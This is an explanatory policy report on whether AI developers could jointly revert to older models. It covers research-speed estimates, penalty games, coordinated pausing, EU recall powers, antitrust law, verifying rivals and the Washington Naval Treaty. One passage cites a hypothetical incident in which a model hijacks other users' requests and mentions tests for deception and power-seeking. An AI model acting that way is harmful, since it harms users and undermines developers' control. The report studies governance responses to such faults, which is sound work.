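The speeds in *AI 2027* are far above what developers reported in 2026. In a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 had made experienced programmers slower.

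Anthropic has also published measures that don't rely on its employees' opinions of their own speed. Its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The company also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with half the time for Claude models from 2025. If that result holds up, a developer that reverted would lose some research judgement as well as programming speed.

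These figures allow a rough estimate of m and n. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain over those 16 points, which gives about 9 per cent more productivity per point. The table applies the same method to smaller total gains and to two reversions discussed earlier, from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 (3.86 points) and from Opus 5 to Opus 4.5 (11.62 points).

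| Assumed gain over 16 points | Progress lost in four months with Opus 4.8 | Progress lost in four months with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.3 months | 0.9 months |
| 2 times | 0.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 4 times | 1.1 months | 2.5 months |

Under the middle assumption, a developer that went back one version would lose 15 per cent of its research speed, and a two-month lead would be gone in about 13 months. The same reversion would make one of Merali's office tasks take only about 2 per cent longer. Reverting could therefore slow research much more than ordinary office work, although the two estimates rest on very different kinds of evidence.

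The table probably overstates the loss because it treats a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research, which also requires computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish, a model that programs better can't speed them up much. But the table may also understate the loss, because it spreads the gain evenly over all 16 points. Recent models probably added more per point than earlier ones, and a developer that reverts gives up the most recent points.

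#### Whether a lost month stays lost

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues is mainly about whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing power. It could if each improvement in a model led to a further improvement at least as large. They estimate that 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient, and that 1 per cent more efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's score. For one extra point to produce another, it must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent (1/0.065). They roughly estimate that it raises effort by only 9 per cent, so one extra point produces about 0.6 of another, and the effect fades.

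That threshold also affects whether a developer that has reverted can catch up. Below it, better models do not fully make up for discoveries getting harder as algorithms improve. A developer that has fallen behind has easier discoveries left to make, so it advances slightly faster than a leader with the same staff and computing. Above the threshold, the leader's better model more than makes up for the harder discoveries, so the gap widens even after the other developer returns to its newest model. By this estimate, a developer that reverted briefly in 2026 could gradually recover what it lost.

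The recovery depends on the developer keeping its staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a slower loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power. If a developer withdraws its newest model from customers as well as from its researchers, it may have less money for the computing power it needs to catch up.

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and expect the 9 per cent to rise as models improve, so the threshold may be close. In a 2025 survey they cite, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth rate of effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, while experienced forecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. His estimate doesn't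 contradict the survey, because a system could build its successor without tripling the rate of progress.

Even if progress accelerates, it may not do so for long, because AI may be good at improving some parts of model training and poor at others. Suppose a training run's computing is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut the computing for that process to nothing, the whole run would still need half as much as before. While the improvement lasts, a developer with an older model falls behind quickly. Once neither the older model nor the newer one can help with the remaining work, m and n are almost equal, and the developer can go back to the older model with little further loss of research speed.

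## Agreements and rules: could rivals revert together?

In the two-firm game, each firm gains 2 by keeping its dangerous new model, whatever its rival does. Both therefore keep their new models and end with 4 each, although they would have 9 each if both went back to their older ones. A rule that takes away the gain of 2 removes the incentive to keep the new model.

### Penalties and payments

Suppose that a regulator charges each firm 2 for keeping its new model in use.

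| | Rival keeps new model | Rival goes back |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps new model | 2, 2 | 9, 2 |
| First firm goes back | 2, 9 | 9, 9 |

With a penalty of 2, each firm earns the same whether it reverts or keeps its new model, and any larger penalty makes reverting the better choice. If both revert, nobody pays anything. Paying 2 to every firm that reverts changes the incentives in the same way, but someone has to fund the total of 4 when both revert. The firms could avoid that cost by agreeing that a firm that keeps its new model pays 2 to a rival that has reverted.

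The penalty needed to make a firm revert depends on how much danger the firm sees. A firm that puts h at 0.4 instead of 3 will revert only if the penalty is above 4.6. A penalty above 5 would make even a firm that saw no danger revert. If the regulator catches only half the firms that break the rule, it has to double these penalties.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version of the payment that shipowners already use. Shipowners belong to mutual insurance associations, called protection and indemnity clubs, which pool their largest losses. AI developers could set up a similar fund to cover part of what a member loses when it has to pull a model. The fund would need rules to stop developers from joining only when they expected to claim. It would also have to avoid rewarding members that released models carelessly because others would share the loss.

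Companies may be rewarded for caution even without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice, but he gives no figures. However, reverting to an older model may make hiring harder.

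Penalties and payments work less well if a serious rival stays outside the scheme. If a third firm keeps its new model and pays no penalty, the two members lose customers to it when they revert together. The outsider's model also still does harm, so each member ends with 10 − 1 − 4 − 3 = 2. If all three firms keep their new models, each ends with 10 − 9 = 1, so the members still gain by reverting, but only by 1. Reverting together is now worthwhile only if h is above 2.5, compared with 0.5 without the outsider, because the members again suffer the relative loss of 4.

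### Restricting every similar model after an incident

In one of the hypothetical incidents in *Deployment corrections*, a developer's model hijacks other users' requests. The developer then shares the details with its competitors and pushes for three rules that would apply to all of them until someone designs a good test for deception and power-seeking. Existing models trained with more than 70 per cent of the faulty model's compute would have no internet access, no one could release a new model above that threshold, and all frontier developers would have to help pay for the test.

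Developers can apply a line based on training compute the same day, without first agreeing on how dangerous each model is. In Merali's sample, training compute grew about sixfold a year, so the line falls a little over two months behind the faulty model. It would cover close competitors and exclude most older models, but it would become less accurate with time. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability in a year, the rule would let through a model trained a year later with 70 per cent of the faulty model's computing, even though it would match one trained with 140 per cent by the old methods.

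The rules also treat the developer that reports the fault worse than its rivals. It has shut its model down and won't bring back earlier ones until it has checked them, while its rivals' models lose only internet access and can still be sold for uses that don't need it. A developer that foresaw this might not report the fault. Rules that put every developer in the same position, or a fund that compensated the one that reported, would make reporting less expensive.

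None of the three rules requires anyone to go back to an older version, and none covers what a developer's own researchers do with a model offline.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a failed test, rather than an accident, triggers a pause. Developers regularly test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the other developers, which pause related work too. They study the capability, put precautions in place and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

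The scheme has four versions, from purely voluntary to legally binding. The last column gives each version's main weakness if developers used the same scheme to go back to older models.

| Version | Why developers would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Only customers' and critics' disapproval makes up for lost business |
| Collective agreement | They have promised one another | May break competition law |
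| Shared auditor | One auditor tests all members' models, and they have agreed to pause if any model fails | Developers can leave or decline to join |
| Legal requirement | The law demands testing and pausing | Takes time to pass and stops at the border |

Developers could turn this into a scheme for reversion by agreeing to return to the last version that passed testing. Anthropic's old promise to replace a model may have given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. If a failed test also stops competitors, admitting the failure puts a developer at much less of a disadvantage.

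But a joint pause can also give developers a reason to report too many problems. A developer that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test, because the investigation would delay the leaders. If an auditor runs the tests for everyone, both over-reporting and under-reporting become harder.

### Orders by a regulator

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk in some other way, the Commission can make that offer binding.

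A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine looks large enough to deter providers from ignoring a request. A developer that withdraws its newest model loses 11.4 per cent of its token revenue, on the upper estimate for Fable 5. If it makes a quarter of its revenue in Europe and loses the same share there, withdrawing the model in Europe for a year would reduce its worldwide revenue by 2.85 per cent, slightly less than the maximum fine.

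The Act applies to everyone who sells a model in the EU, wherever it was made, so it could bind both American and Chinese developers in that market. This makes it better suited to a joint reversion than a national order that covers only domestic companies. But each request under Article 93 goes to one provider. If the Commission acted against a single developer, as the US government did with Fable 5, European customers could move to a competitor. To prevent this, the Commission would have to send requests to all the providers of similar models at about the same time, and it would need evidence about each.

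The Act also mostly does not restrict research. A recital says that its duties for model providers should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore withdraw its newest model from European customers and keep using it to develop the next one. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by.

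### What companies and governments proposed in 2026

In the second half of 2026, American developers discussed joint restraint, mostly for future models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement in July that progress might soon have to slow and that no lab could slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. The letter concerns the automation of AI research and makes no request about models that customers already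 use.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, set out three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

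They did not all mean the same thing by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If every developer did that, customers would go without the best models while the developers kept competing in research.

Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and none of his three steps would require anyone to revert to an older model. He came closer to proposing that in an earlier essay, June's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued that governments should have authority to intervene in the deployment of AI systems that present significant risks. That authority could cover systems already in use.

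On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that its provisions on internal controls and outside auditors are voluntary and have no legal force. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could help with a joint reversion, because either government could use it to warn the other of a dangerous fault in a certain kind of model. Neither arrangement requires a company to withdraw a model.

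#### Since October

Anthropic has since acted on some of Amodei's ideas. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR have had employee-like access to its new models since mid-October. The company has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using that model in research on future models, except for safety work.

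That wait is a small reversion inside the company, since its researchers have to use the older model for two more weeks. Under the middle assumption in the earlier table of research speeds, a developer using a model one version old loses about 15 per cent of its research speed, so a 14-day wait would set it back about two days. In his second essay, Amodei proposes that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would set a developer back 9 to 14 days at the same rate. If the law applied to every developer, they would all lose about the same amount of progress, and none would fall behind the others.

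Amodei also proposes independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Punto Informatico thinks a law on AI development is more likely under the new Democratic majority in Congress, but Trump could veto it.

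So far, rivals have not held back in return. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects to the proposed law because he thinks established developers would end up writing rules that keep others out. He also thinks Amodei has given no thought to who would restrain the regulator.

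### Competition law

Competition law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to sell a worse product. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies thinking of slowing down together, explains how American courts might treat such an agreement. Courts judge some agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Others, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, are automatically illegal, and a safety argument is unlikely to make them lawful.

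How antitrust law treats an agreement depends a good deal on its form. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A joint reversion looks worse than either, because the companies would be taking away something their customers already have. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from engineers who had refused to bid against each other on price and claimed that competition would lead to unsafe work.

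Developers already face a lawsuit alleging much less than a joint reversion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots accuse them of agreeing to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers want safer AI but object to leaving safety to private agreements between the companies. After a joint reversion, customers could prove such a loss much more easily, because they could compare the withdrawn model with its less capable replacement.

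US antitrust agencies could reduce the uncertainty by issuing new guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November whether agreements to slow down should have special protection. Hardly any wanted Congress to pass an exemption, but most saw some value in guidance. For example, companies could ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert said that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse.

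A legal duty to revert avoids most of the problem, because companies that obey the same order have not made an agreement. Developers can also lawfully act on their own, for example by reverting and publishing their evidence of a fault. However, the two-firm game suggests that rivals would follow only if they became very worried themselves.

### Checking that a rival has gone back

Customers can't see which model a developer's own researchers use, so OpenAI and Anthropic might both revert their public models while each suspects the other of still using its best model for research.

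Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. To verify a reversion, an evaluator might check which model the company's programming tools call and how much computing power each model uses. Rivals would learn little from these checks if the company controlled what evaluators published. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Amodei also wants evaluators to be free to publish their main findings without the company editing them.

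Even a well-informed evaluator could miss some evasions. A developer might train a smaller model to imitate the newest one and pass the smaller model off as harmless. After reverting, the developer would also still benefit from whatever the newest model had already produced, such as code, training data and experimental results.

Cloud companies could provide a second check. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most AI services, particularly large ones, run on computer clusters owned by cloud companies. These companies know how much computing each customer uses, because they bill for it. They could report unusual use, but they couldn't easily tell an old model from a new one. A developer with its own data centres would also escape this check.

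#### A model that can return overnight

A developer that withdraws a model normally keeps its parameters and can redeploy it within hours. An agreement could require developers to delete the parameters, but then they could not repair the model, and anyone with a stolen or hidden copy could still run it.

The same ease of return also helps to enforce an agreement, because a developer that catches its rival cheating can restore its own model just as quickly. Suppose the results in the two-firm game are monthly and the firms agree to revert for six months. A firm that secretly keeps its new model gains 2 a month until its rival finds out and restores its own new model. Both then earn 4 a month instead of 9, so the cheating firm loses 5 a month for the rest of the period. If discovery takes one month, it gains 2 and loses 25. A firm that cheats from the start comes out ahead only if it goes undetected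 for more than 4.3 months.

The threat weakens towards the end of the agreement, when a firm that cheats has few months of cooperation left to lose. Each firm might then return to its more capable model early because it expects the other to do so. Developers could reduce this danger by agreeing to resume when the repaired models pass a test, so that nobody knows the end date in advance.

The threat also works poorly where a short advantage can decide the outcome. A firm that secretly used its newest model for research would keep what it had learned even after its rival found out. An army that restored its newest model the night before an attack might not care what happened to the agreement. 24 Chasa reports that Amodei thinks a broad international slowdown or pause is unlikely in the near future because compliance would be hard to verify and participants might cheat. He thinks it would be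 easier to ban plainly dangerous uses of AI, test models jointly before release, or limit the speed at which AI improves itself.

### Models that nobody can recall

Even if every developer of closed models reverted to less capable versions, customers could switch to open-weight models. Suppose these usually trail the best closed models by four months, slightly longer than the open-weight Kimi K3's lag behind GPT-5.6 Sol in September.

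If all closed developers went back by 3.3 months, the step from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, open-weight models would catch up with them in about three weeks. After four months, anybody could download a model as capable as the withdrawn ones. If they went back ten months, they would immediately be six months behind open-weight models. An agreement among closed developers can therefore support only a small step back for a short time, unless it also slows the makers of open-weight models.

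Withdrawing the best closed models might also slow open-weight developers to some extent, if they rely on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. But a developer that had already collected the answers could go on using them, and nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress depends on distillation. Amodei wants measures against unauthorized distillation for other reasons, mainly to keep China from catching up.

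Regulators could also act against the companies that run open-weight models for others. A firm can in principle run such a model on its own machines, but the largest models need a lot of expensive hardware, and O'Brien and colleagues note that computing is usually cheapest in a data centre. A government could order cloud companies to stop offering a particular model without finding every copy. That would keep most businesses from switching to it. It would do little against a criminal or a foreign army with its own computers, so the order would do more to help reverting developers keep customers than to protect the public from the worst misuse.

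So far, few of the American firms in Ramp's data pay for platforms that offer these models, but more presumably would if closed models got worse.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Five naval powers once agreed to destroy weapons they already had. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, in service or under construction, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons. The final treaty, which France and Italy also signed in February 1922, changed some details but kept the principle. It let Britain keep 22 of these large ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10, and aimed at a long-term tonnage ratio of 5:5:3. With some exceptions, the signatories also agreed not to build new ones for ten years.

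The three main navies shrank together, so each lost little strength relative to the others. They also saved a great deal of money by avoiding a new round of building that would have strained all their budgets, so in absolute terms they arguably gained. AI developers can't expect the same gain, since a joint reversion would leave them all with a product worth less to customers. They also have to worry about open-weight models, whereas hardly any country outside the treaty could have built a competing battle fleet, and the Treaty of Versailles already limited Germany's.

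A navy had to sink a ship, break it up or turn it into a target. It had six months to make the ship unfit for combat and eighteen to finish scrapping it. The treaty had no inspectors. Governments relied on official notifications, naval attachés and the difficulty of hiding a battleship, which took years to build in a shipyard. They could count ships easily, but checking their weight was harder. Italy built cruisers well over the limit of 10,000 tons, and the British had a chance to confirm this only in 1936, when the cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar.

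The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed by building many of them until another treaty limited the number in 1930. An agreement that covered AI models on sale but not those in the laboratory would probably shift competition to the laboratory in the same way.

The Washington treaty ended because Japan no longer accepted its place in the 5:5:3 ratio. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the ratio from the start, and they gained influence in the 1930s as Japan expanded in China. Japan asked for equality, failed to get it and gave notice in December 1934. The treaty required two years' notice, so its limits held until the end of 1936, and even then a navy that wanted more battleships had to spend years building them. An AI agreement could also require notice, perhaps of a few weeks, but a developer that broke it could put its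 newest model back into service the same day.
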